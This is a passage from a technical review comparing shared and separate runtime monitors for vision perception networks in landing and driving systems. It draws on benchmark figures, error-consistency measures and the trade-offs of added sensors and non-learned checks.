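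The position and image-property monitors were separate, and the logit monitor was shared. The position monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range of a normal landing approach. In flight, these values would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. The image-property monitor measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 images.

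| Monitor | Errors caught (safety gain) | Joint failures (residual hazard) | False alarms (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Logits | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three in series | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors had almost equal safety gains, but their alarm rates differed. The image-property monitor raised an alarm on 19.1% of the images and caught 20.3% of the errors, barely more than the 19.1% that random alarms at the same rate would have caught. The position monitor raised alarms on 20.5% of the images and caught 22.8% of the errors. The logit monitor raised alarms on only 10.6% of the images and caught 19.8% of the errors, nearly twice as many as random alarms at that rate would have caught.

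On ordinary images, only the shared monitor's alarms correlated much with the detector's errors. This is evidence more against these two separate monitors than against separation in general, because four numbers per picture describe a landing scene only crudely. The position monitor also has a different purpose, which is to keep the aircraft within the conditions the detector was designed for.

The image-property monitor rejected 19.1% of images, far more than expected from its design. It raises an alarm when a property takes one of the most extreme values seen in training, and Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example of the cut-off. Even cutting 1% off both ends of all four properties would reject at most 8% of images like the training ones. The monitor probably rejected more because the new runways looked so different.

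With all three monitors in series, the system rejected 40.8% of the images, and the detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted ones. The logit monitor alone rejected 10.6% and lowered the error rate on accepted images from 20.2% to 18.1%. Dario and colleagues conclude that current availability is too low for safety-critical use.

Experiments by Guérin and colleagues show that a better separate OOD monitor would not solve this problem. They took two classifier designs trained on small images and paired each training set with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with changed appearance and three with adversarial attacks. They then simulated a perfect OOD monitor by using the known source of each image. This monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, and it missed a larger share with changed appearance and attacks than with new classes.

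The share of errors that an OOD monitor misses depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 8% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. If the test has equal numbers of both, a perfect OOD monitor misses 0.08/1.08 = 7.4% of the errors. If only one image in 100 shows a new class, it misses 0.0792/0.0892 = 89%. Driving is closer to the second case, so a benchmark that is half unfamiliar images makes OOD detection look much more useful than it would be on the road.

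The six real monitors in that study all take their input from the network, so the results don't show how shared monitors compare with separate ones. The researchers did find a simple way to improve the box-based monitor described earlier. When they fitted it without the training images that the network had misclassified, the share of network errors it caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77 on average, and the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at 0.68.

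Ferreira and colleagues tested shared and separate monitors in their 2021 benchmark on LeNet, a very small classifier with about 100,000 weights. The separate monitor learned to reconstruct familiar images and raised an alarm when a reconstruction was poor. One shared monitor checked whether activations in a hidden layer stayed within the range seen in training, and the other was ODIN, which uses the logits. They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for a perfect result, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong.

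On familiar images, every monitor made the system worse. With traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone, 0.51 with the separate monitor, 0.64 with the activation monitor and 0.50 with ODIN, because alarms cancelled correct answers. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.74 alone and 0.53, 0.61 and 0.64 with the same three monitors, respectively. Across all 79 test sets, the differences between the monitors were not statistically significant, and many scores were close to zero.

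The thresholds explain part of this. The separate monitor raised an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeded the training average, which alone rejects roughly half of familiar images. ODIN divided the logits by 1,000, so with 43 kinds of traffic sign the top probability was always close to 1/43, or 0.0233. Its threshold was 0.0237, and it raised alarms on 85% or more of the familiar signs. A test at equal false-alarm rates could have ranked the three quite differently, so finding no difference is weak evidence in either direction.

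### Whether the two kinds miss the same errors

The runway study also tested monitors in pairs. Of the detector's 447 or so errors on ordinary images, the image-property monitor caught about 91 and the logit monitor about 88. Together they caught about 157, so they had about 22 in common. If their catches were independent, they would have about 18 in common (91 × 88/447). Neither monitor caught the other 290 or so errors, compared with an expected 286 under independence.

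The same holds under medium frosted blur, an artificial effect like looking through frosted glass. The detector erred on about 854 images with this blur. Both monitors missed about 608 of those errors, compared with the 611 expected if their misses were unrelated.

Using both kinds of monitor together is worthwhile because each catches errors the other misses, roughly as often as expected by chance. The pair still misses 65% of the errors on ordinary images, since each monitor alone misses about 80%.

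These figures describe how the two monitors relate to each other, and degrading the images shows how each one relates to the network.

### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of artificial damage to the same 2,212 images, each at three strengths. The table gives selected figures calculated from their results. For each monitor, it compares the share of all images that triggered an alarm with the share of the detector's errors that did. A monitor whose alarms are unrelated to the errors has the same value in both columns.

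| Condition | Detector wrong | Image properties: alarms | Image properties: errors caught | Logits: alarms | Logits: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 19.1% | 20.3% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% | 12.6% | 20.7% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 100% | 30.2% | 33.7% |
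| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | 13.2% | 5.8% |

Under heavy noise, the logit monitor did far worse than random alarms. It rejected 46% of the images that the detector got right and only 6% of those it got wrong. This fits the earlier explanation that the noise stopped the detector from producing boxes. Where the detector still found the runway, the monitor had logits to score and often flagged them as abnormal.

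Within each condition, the image-property monitor's two columns are nearly equal, so it gave almost no information about which images the detector would get wrong. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the monitor raised alarms about as often as on undamaged images, presumably because the blur hardly changes the four properties.

The image-property monitor is useful when conditions vary. If 95% of the images are ordinary and 5% have heavy noise, the detector is wrong on 23.3% of all images. The image-property monitor raises alarms on 23% of images and catches 34% of the errors, while the logit monitor raises alarms on 11% and catches 17%. Half of the errors the image-property monitor catches come from the noisy 5%. Rejecting those images discards few correct results, because the detector is wrong on four out of five of them.

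Dario and colleagues therefore recommend using a separate monitor to filter out clearly unusual images, then using the monitor that reads the network for finer decisions on the rest. Their data support that order. But the study tested only a simple separate monitor, so it doesn't show how a learned one would perform. All its images came from a simulator, with the damage added by software.

The older benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues shows similar extremes. On traffic-sign images with heavy snow, the separate monitor scored 0.81, and the two shared ones scored 0.01 and 0.16. On CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, the separate monitor scored 0.47, and the shared ones scored at or slightly below zero. On traffic-sign images with heavy fog, however, the separate monitor scored −0.28, which is worse than guessing, and raised alarms on 93% of the familiar images.

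### Foundation encoders on street scenes

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger separate monitors than the simple or small ones described so far. The perception network was DeepLabV3+, which assigns a class such as road or person to every pixel. It had a ResNet-50 backbone and was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes filmed mostly in German cities.

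For the separate monitors, they passed the Cityscapes training images through a foundation encoder, a general-purpose image model trained on very large data, and modelled where the resulting features lie. A new image is suspicious if its features fall where the model gives a low density. One of the models, a Gaussian mixture, describes the features as a sum of several bell-shaped clouds. Another, a normalizing flow, is an invertible network *g* that reshapes the features into a single standard bell curve *N*. The density of a feature vector *f* is then

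*p*(*f*) = *N*(*g*(*f*)) · |det *J*|

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g* at *f*. The last factor corrects for stretching. With a single feature and *g*(*f*) = (*f* − 5)/2, the factor is 1/2. A value of 5 maps to 0 and gets a density of 0.399/2 = 0.199. A value of 9 maps to 2 and gets 0.054/2 = 0.027, so it is more suspicious.

Keser and colleagues compared these monitors with seven scores computed from DeepLabV3+ itself. They used four kinds of OOD images: Lost and Found images of real hazards on the road, and Cityscapes images with an object painted in by a generative model, with dense artificial fog, or with artificial rain on the lens. The table gives AUROCs, with a range where a row covers several scores or both density models.

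| Monitor | Road hazards | Painted-in objects | Dense fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own scores, without GradNorm | 0.50–0.68 | 0.49–0.61 | 0.49–0.69 | 0.42–0.77 |
| Network's own GradNorm score | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Separate ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Separate ResNet-50 from CLIP | 0.82–0.90 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.85–0.95 |
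| Separate Swin-B, trained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Separate Swin-B from Grounding DINO | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Swin-B is a larger network than ResNet-50, and Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects from text descriptions. The separate encoders did better on unfamiliar objects in almost every comparison. The network's own scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 on the real road hazards, compared with 0.82 to 0.95 for the foundation encoders.

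GradNorm measures the size of the gradient on the network's weights when its output is pushed towards equal probability for every class. In dense fog it reached 0.98, well above the CLIP encoder's 0.85 to 0.86, although the best Grounding DINO monitor still beat it. Fog changes the whole image and therefore the whole network's response, while a box on the road changes a few pixels. Keser and colleagues explain GradNorm's below-chance score on the painted-in objects in much the same way. A shared monitor can therefore detect one kind of shift very well and fail on another.

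The comparison between the two ResNet-50 encoders is the clearest in the study because only their training differs. CLIP's broader training helped with new objects and hurt in fog. The comparison between the network's scores and the separate encoders is harder to interpret, because the separate monitors used density models and the network's scores used other methods, such as nearest-neighbour distance and the energy score. The main results include no density model fitted to DeepLabV3+'s own features, so they can't show whether the advantage comes from a separate encoder or from better modelling of features.

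The energy score had an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.50, about chance level, on all four tests, including dense fog. A score designed for classifying whole images may not work well on a network that classifies every pixel, especially if averaging over the image hides the region that matters. If so, the study understates how well the network's scores can perform.

The Grounding DINO result is also the best from 19 encoders and five scoring methods, and the researchers selected it on the same test sets. With a plain average of similarities to the training images, the same encoder scored only 0.60 on the painted-in objects. At the FPR95 threshold, a monitor using a large DINOv2 encoder accepted at least 70% of the densely foggy images. In thin fog, even the monitor with the best encoder in the main results accepted 36% of the images. A builder who picks a foundation encoder without testing it on the relevant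 shifts may get a poor monitor.

These tests measure whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar input. Only one experiment by Keser and colleagues connects the alarms to the network's errors. They ran the Cityscapes-trained networks on the Indian Driving Dataset and used the Grounding DINO monitor to rank its images by similarity to Cityscapes. Then they kept only the most similar images and measured the networks' mean intersection over union on them, which is the overlap between predicted and true areas averaged over classes.

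| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

The scores rise steadily for all three networks, so the separate monitor provides some information about their errors even though it has no access to them. A car maker could therefore use it when a supplier doesn't disclose the networks' weights. But discarding three quarters of the images raises the scores by only 4 to 6 points, and the test doesn't include the comparison a builder would want, with a filter based on the network's own confidence.

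The filtering test also differs from how the monitor would run in a car, because it ranks the Indian images among themselves. In the longer version of the paper, Keser and colleagues report that the same monitor separated the German Cityscapes images from the Indian ones with an FPR95 of 0. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the German images, it would therefore raise an alarm on practically every Indian one. A car with that threshold would not drive in India at all, even though the network handles many of the Indian images reasonably well.

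### Predicting missed people

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test closest to the pedestrian detector case, because they scored monitors against whether YOLOv8 missed a person. They counted an image as "unsafe" if any person in it lacked a matching box. They used 2,693 COCO images containing 10,777 people.

Their own monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), combines both sources of features. DINO turns the image into one list of 768 numbers. A trained part reduces this list to 64 numbers, and another reduces YOLOv8's three feature grids to 64 numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two short lists *a* and *b*:

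*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score *s* is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Training raises *s* on images where YOLOv8 found everyone and lowers it on images where YOLOv8 missed someone. The monitor accepts an image if *s* exceeds 0.843.

The design aims to fail safely. Two random lists of 64 numbers have a similarity of about 0, give or take 0.125, so random output from either model should trigger an alarm. However, a trained encoder may not produce random output for a strange image. If neither model responds to a person in the dark, both could produce the ordinary features of an empty road, which would match. The two lists also aren't independent, because the YOLOv8 side uses DINO's features as input before the comparison.

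The competing monitors each used one source. GRAM records the range of correlations between channels in YOLOv8's grids, KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training image, and ViM used only its residual in this test. The researchers fitted all three to safe images only. They also tested DINO on its own, once with ViM's residual and once with a small classifier trained on the safe and unsafe labels.

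For each monitor, the table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted. Every threshold was set so that about 5% of the safe images in a tuning set would trigger an alarm. The last column averages the results over six kinds of shifted images. Only the weather images resemble driving, and the others are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures and tattoos.

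| Monitor | COCO | Weather | Sketches | Average of six shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| GRAM, YOLOv8's features | 65.4% | 67.8% | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| KNN, YOLOv8's features | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.7% | 32.8% |
| ViM, YOLOv8's features | 65.5% | 67.3% | 34.1% | 32.4% |
| ViM, DINO's features | 65.2% | 66.6% | 34.0% | 31.7% |
| Classifier with labels, DINO's features | 69.1% | 65.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
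| KGFP with labels, both | 84.5% | 71.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |

On COCO, KGFP separates safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929, while the three monitors on YOLOv8's features stayed barely above chance. The published figures don't include the conditional miss rate, but they are enough to calculate an upper bound. YOLOv8 found about 6,930 of the 10,777 people and missed 3,847. In the images KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 missed 15.5% of the people. Even if those images contained all 6,930 people found, they would contain only 6,930 × 15.5/84.5 = 1,271 of the missed ones. KGFP therefore rejected images containing at least 67% of the missed people, which is a strong result for a monitor with few false alarms, if the 5% setting held on the test images.

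#### Labels or separation

The gap between 65% and 84.5% doesn't isolate the benefit of adding a separate encoder, because KGFP also learned from labelled failures and the three monitors on YOLOv8's features did not. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and point to fairer comparisons that use the same labels. The classifier on DINO's features alone reached 69.1%. An ordinary classifier on both sets of features reached 83.7%, so most of KGFP's success doesn't depend on the cosine similarity.

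These results show that DINO alone is not enough, even with labels. This makes sense, since DINO's features don't depend on what YOLOv8 did with the image. The comparison also used only a single DINO summary of the whole image, which could easily lose a small person in the background, while it used the full grids of YOLOv8's features.

The study does not include a monitor trained on the same labels with YOLOv8's features alone. If such a monitor reached 80%, DINO would add little, and a shared-backbone monitor would be the sensible choice for a small onboard computer. If it reached only 70%, the separate encoder would be essential. Evidence from other detectors suggests that labels matter a lot. Keser and Knoll's error predictor uses only the detector's features and still did well on KITTI. That result comes from other detectors and images, so it can't replace the missing test, but it makes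 it unsafe to credit DINO with the whole improvement.

The choice of foundation encoder mattered little. With CLIP, DINOv2 or SigLIP (another model trained on images with captions) in place of DINO, the result on COCO stayed between 84.4% and 85.1%, although these models differ in size by a factor of five. All of them may supply the same useful information, or the result may depend mostly on YOLOv8's features.

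*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) compares monitors for robot controllers that turn images and instructions into movements. Over 600 recorded attempts, monitors that read the controller's internal features predicted failure best overall, which favours shared monitors.

*ReAP* (2026) gives some support to a separate encoder. Averaging the features of a frozen DINOv2 scored 0.635 on its main measure, compared with 0.622 for the strongest competing method. Training a feature extractor on labelled failures raised the score to 0.671, so the labels added more than the change of method did. In plots, neither DINOv2's features nor those inside the controller clearly separated successful from failed attempts until training on failures reshaped them. *ReAP* tested controllers rather than perception networks, so the results are only suggestive for a pedestrian detector.

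#### Crowds, training images and shifted images

KGFP may be responding to crowded scenes rather than to the failures themselves. The COCO test images contain four people on average. If YOLOv8 found each person independently with a probability of 64.3%, it would find everyone in 64% of images with one person but in only 17% of images with four. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising crowds, which is easy to do from YOLOv8's features. The study has no baseline that just counts the detector's boxes, which would show how much of KGFP's performance comes from recognising crowds. A monitor that mainly reacts to crowds would be of little use to a driver alone on a country road at night.

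The monitor also learned from images that YOLOv8 had trained on. Yatbaz and colleagues avoid this by holding some images back for their predictors. Zimmermann and colleagues also set the threshold on images from the same training set, so the false-alarm rate on new images may not be 5%. The good COCO result suggests that the monitor worked despite this, but a builder should use held-out images both to train the monitor and to set its threshold.

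KGFP's advantage shrinks on shifted images. Its average is 34.2%, only 1.4 points above KNN on YOLOv8's features, and on sketches it trails both KNN and ViM. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar images and new domains, which contradicts its own results. On the weather images, KGFP raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. By the same calculation as before, this means it rejected images containing at least 22% of the missed people, compared with 67% on COCO.

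The averages also show that a gate can do little when the detector itself is failing. YOLOv8 found 29.1% of people in the shifted images, and even with the best monitor it missed about two in three people in the images that the monitor accepted. In the weather column, the relevant one for a pedestrian monitor, a combined monitor is about three points better than a shared one without labels, and the classifier on DINO's features alone is slightly worse than no monitor.

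### What each study supports

| Study | What it compared | What it supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues, 2021 | One separate and two shared monitors on a tiny classifier | Badly set thresholds can make a system worse than it was without a monitor | Which kind is better at equal false-alarm rates |
| Guérin and colleagues | A simulated perfect OOD monitor and six shared monitors | Even perfect OOD detection misses errors on familiar images | How shared and separate monitors compare in practice |
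| Dario and colleagues | Two simple separate monitors and a logit monitor on a runway detector | The shared monitor is more precise on ordinary images and can fail badly with the network under noise; the two kinds miss largely different errors | How a learned separate monitor would do |
| Keser and colleagues | Seven scores from a segmentation network and many foundation encoders | Separate encoders find unfamiliar objects better; a shared score can match most of them in dense fog | Joint failures, or whether separation or the density model made the difference |
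| Zimmermann and colleagues | Monitors on YOLOv8's features, on DINO's and on both | Labelled failures plus both sets of features predict missed people well on familiar images | How well YOLOv8's features would do alone with the same labels |
| *Progress Probes $P^2$* and *ReAP* | Monitors for robot controllers | Internal features and failure labels both help to predict failures | Anything direct about perception networks |

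## Choosing a more independent checker

The published tests don't show how separate a checker should be, so a builder has to decide which shared causes are worth removing. The table lists six kinds of checker from least to most separate. The order is rough because a checker can drop one shared item and keep another that matters more.

| Checker | What it no longer shares | What stays shared | Cost | What speaks for it |
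|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of early layers | The network's later layers | First layers, camera, training images, labels | Little computing; alarms on whole kinds of difficult scene | Cheap, and a defect in later layers can't reach it |
| Second network, same data | All weights | Camera, training images, labels | Up to a second full network; alarms from its own false boxes | It responds to the network's actual errors |
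| Foundation encoder | Weights and most training images | Camera, often the data for the threshold | A large extra network; alarms on harmless novelty | Good at finding unfamiliar objects |
| Learned checker on another sensor | Camera and preprocessing as well | Often the places driven and the labels; fog | A sensor and a network; its own false detections | Covers camera faults and darkness |
| Check without learning | Training images and labels as well | Processor, sometimes the camera | Modest computing; alarms on harmless obstacles | Engineers can inspect every rule |
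| Monitor of named conditions | The content of the single image, if another device measures the conditions | The drives that showed which conditions are bad | Almost no computing; can rule out driving in a whole condition | People can read and challenge its rules |

### An earlier layer

Having the monitor read an earlier layer is the easiest change, but it removes the least dependence on the shared backbone. The monitor avoids defects in the later layers but also loses what they compute, as *TRIM*'s predictor did. This option suits a team whose probes show that the first blocks still hold evidence that the later ones drop.

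### A second network trained on the same data

A car can run a second detector beside the first and raise an alarm when the second finds a person where the first has no box. Because this check compares the two outputs, it responds to the first detector's particular weaknesses, unlike a monitor that reads only the image. But it works only if the two networks miss different people.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this. Suppose two networks are right on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the images. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on a share

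*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

If *c*_obs is the share on which this really happens, error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

κ is 0 if the networks' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. In the earlier fog example, the network and the monitor were each right on 80% of images, so *c*_exp is 0.68. They were both right or both wrong on 78%, which gives κ = 0.10/0.32 = 0.31.

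If both networks have the same error rate *e*, the second network also fails on a fraction *e* + κ(1 − *e*) of the first one's errors. With *e* = 5%, the second network catches 95% of the errors at κ = 0, 66.5% at κ = 0.3 and 28.5% at κ = 0.7.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet. The highest κ was 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and depth. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate visual system reached 0.711. Pairs of people averaged 0.331 on those images, and ResNet-50 paired with a person averaged 0.068. The networks and people mostly failed on different images, so image difficulty alone does not explain the networks' shared errors. Their common training set is a likelier cause. These were classifiers tested on unusual images, so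 the figures don't carry over to pedestrian detectors, but they are a reason to measure κ before paying for a second network.

Some shared errors come from the images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) counted 823 skin images that every tested model misclassified, against 0 to 3 expected by chance, and links such errors to ambiguous images. If a photograph holds too little evidence of the person, running another network on the same photograph won't help. Wrong labels can also inflate κ, because two networks that both give the right answer are scored as both wrong. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), benchmarks derived from ImageNet have estimated label error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's.

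#### Which differences reduce shared errors

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied 82 image classifiers. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in increasingly large ways, mostly using models with 74–78% accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. Errors overlapped most when only the random starting weights differed. The overlap fell progressively for models with different training settings, architectures, training objectives and datasets, in that order.

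Averaging the outputs of ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) and ALIGN, a model trained on web images and captions (75.5%), gave 83.4% accuracy, with about 29% fewer errors than ResNet-50 alone. In another pair, CLIP did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on images of nature. Less accurate models also improved more accurate ones if their training was different enough, so a checker on a small computer doesn't need to match the network's accuracy.

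Other results also support the view that data matter more than architecture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with altered textures lowered error consistency more than switching to another convolutional design. The evidence on training objectives is less clear. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) reports that networks trained with different objectives make less similar predictions. But *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained with and without labels failed on the same images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had only two models in this category, so their result doesn't settle the question.

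A team that trains a second detector should change the training images first, for example by using images from other cities, labeled by other annotators. Giving the job to a second team is not enough, as Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with separately written programs showed.

#### When the two networks disagree

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, describe a wrapper that withholds a classifier's answer when uncertainty measures indicate it may be wrong. This turns some wrong answers into missing ones, but also withholds some correct ones. One of the measures is agreement with a second classifier, weighted by that classifier's certainty. Two classifiers that are both wrong may still choose different classes, which exposes the error. When two detectors both miss a pedestrian, no such disagreement exposes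 the error, because neither draws a box.

The car can ignore cases where only its own network draws a box, since it already reacts to that box. The false alarms then come from the second detector's false boxes. Lowering that detector's confidence threshold increases both coverage and false alarms.

### A foundation encoder on the same image

A foundation encoder has its own weights and learned from other images, so the checker doesn't necessarily inherit gaps in the driving dataset. Some of these encoders found unfamiliar objects well in the street-scene tests. However, foundation encoders take a lot of computing time, and a new but harmless scene can trigger an alarm.

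The encoder's training data matter more than its architecture. *Great Models Think Alike* (2023) checks a classifier by comparing a new image's nearest neighbors in the classifier's feature space with its nearest neighbors in that of a separately pretrained model. Models pretrained on the same dataset gave similar signals, whatever their architecture. The researchers recommend choosing models with different pretraining data when several perform about equally well.

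#### Whether large vision models are becoming more alike

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. If so, separate foundation encoders will become less independent over time. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes part of the evidence. As *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises the objection, some of the apparent agreement may be chance correlation, which is more likely in larger models.

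*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 18 models. On chest X-rays, larger models agreed more with the others (rank correlation 0.575), and so did newer ones (0.508). Neither correlation stayed significant once the researchers held the number of features fixed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) used several encoders as the base for models trained to predict the next state of a scene. During training, the versions built on MAE and SigLIP became more similar to the one built on DINOv2, while the version built on a ResNet remained the least similar.

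All three concern features, and models with similar features don't necessarily make the same errors. There is less direct evidence on errors, and it is mixed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. Pairs of models tended to fail on the same samples when both models' answers depended little on the picture, even in a pair with separate image encoders. Yet *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* relies on two large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, because their error patterns are uncorrelated. Outside vision, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors. A builder can't tell from the names of two encoders whether their errors are independent, and should measure κ on the relevant road images.

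#### Features learned without the task's labels

An encoder that learns without the task's labels may leave out what the task needs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* calls this label blindness. The argument can be followed with photographs of faces:

1. Each photograph contains two unrelated things, whose face it is and what expression it shows.
2. A network trains without labels on a task that needs only the first, such as matching two altered copies of the same photograph.
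3. If the network keeps only what this task needs, its features carry no information about expressions.
4. Restricting the training photographs to certain expressions doesn't help, because expression and identity are unrelated.
5. A monitor built on these features can't tell a new expression from the familiar ones.

The third step is an idealisation, since real networks keep more than they need, so the researchers also tested the idea. They hid a random quarter of the classes in each dataset and checked whether a monitor flagged them as unfamiliar. This test is harder than the usual benchmarks because the hidden classes look much like the others. The table gives the AUROCs.

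| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, maximum softmax | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Trained without labels, nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Trained without labels, Mahalanobis distance | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| CLIPN, a detector built on CLIP | 0.442 | 0.811 | 0.849 |

CLIPN did well on cars and dishes, probably because its training images came with captions that name them. It did worse than chance on facial expressions, where the captions rarely tie words like "angry" to a face. The classifier that used labels did better than the methods that didn't, but it was still weak, accepting 81% to 89% of images from the hidden classes at the FPR95 setting.

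A street encoder could have the same problem with a person on an electric scooter. Most encoders might represent the scene much like any other street with a pedestrian, although the detector may treat the two very differently. A team can run the same test by leaving scooter riders out of the monitor's normal images and checking whether it flags them. If it doesn't, the monitor needs labels from the task. Label blindness matters less if the checker only has to detect thick fog or a failed camera, which change the whole image.

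#### When the network uses the same encoder

A monitor built on a foundation encoder is no longer separate from the perception network if the network uses the same encoder. For example, a detector and a monitor that are both built on DINOv2 share a backbone, even if they come from different suppliers. Teams have a strong incentive to share the encoder, because running it once for both saves most of the monitor's computation.

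Fine-tuning the detector's copy of the backbone doesn't make it independent. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that a foundation model's errors carry over into models fine-tuned from it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a language model that also handles images and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Before relying on a foundation encoder as a checker, a buyer should ask the perception network's supplier which pretrained weights the network started from and which images were used to train them.

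### Another sensor

Only a different sensor can supply evidence that the camera never recorded. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated camera faults and found that most detectors tolerated scratches and dirt well, while ice and condensation severely affected all of them. A second camera of the same type on the same windscreen would probably ice over too, so it would add little independence. Detectors that combine two cameras also failed badly when just one was faulty. Feeding another sensor's data into the network therefore doesn't replace a checker that uses that sensor on its own.

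A laser scanner has weaknesses too. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022), laser-based detectors found a roughly constant share of cars up to 30 metres, and a declining share beyond that. Simulated disturbances lowered the share at every distance. Heavy fog weakens both cameras and lasers, and if the two sensors sit close together on the car, a van hides the person behind it from both. A learned laser detector may also depend on the same annotators and cities as the camera network, two dependencies the new sensor was meant to remove.

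The car also needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, note that the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo describe diverse sensors but contain little about resolving such conflicts. When the network may have missed a pedestrian, the cautious rule is to slow down for any obstacle in the car's path that the network's detections don't account for.

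### Checks that use no learning

Törngren and colleagues favour simple, model-based algorithms for the supervising part, because engineers can then predict and inspect what it does. Such a check has no training images or labels to share. What it can catch varies a great deal:

- A check of physical limits compares a box with the laws of perspective. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a box 200 pixels tall around someone 20 metres away implies a height of 200 × 20/1,000 = 4 metres, so the box or the distance is wrong. This finds false boxes but not missed people.
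- A check of motion over time raises an alarm when a pedestrian disappears without having left the scene. It bridges gaps of a few frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) treats detector errors as persistent, because a detector is likely to fail again on the same object in the same surroundings. Someone the detector has never found can't disappear from its output.
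- A check against a map can test the camera. If the map shows a large sign ahead and no camera frame contains it, something may be blocking the lens. The map holds no pedestrians.
- A check of geometry uses distance measurements to look for solid objects in the car's path. Of these four checks, only this one can find a person whom the detector has missed in every frame.

Inconsistencies can reveal errors even without a second kind of sensor. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes how to look for them in the output of ordinary camera detectors, and cites earlier work that compares a network's outputs on an image and its mirror image. These methods still depend on the same camera, and usually on the detector's own output.

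Like the factory robot's rule, a geometric rule cannot distinguish a child from a bush. Restricting it to the strip of road the car is about to cover, and to obstacles without a matching detector box, removes many false alarms, but a child running towards the road then triggers an alarm only after entering that strip.

### A monitor of named conditions

A monitor can check whether the network usually works in the current conditions, instead of checking objects. Such a monitor resembles the environmental guard in the safety monitor template of Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), which also includes a health guard and a behaviour guard.

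Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built such a monitor from fuzzy rules, which apply to a degree instead of fully or not at all. It describes each image by the weather, the type of road, the time of day and five measures of image quality, such as brightness and blur. Distance to the object is not among them, although it strongly affects detection. The learning method groups similar images around a typical example. An image at distance *d* from that example belongs to the group to the degree

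μ = 1 / (1 + *d*²/σ²)

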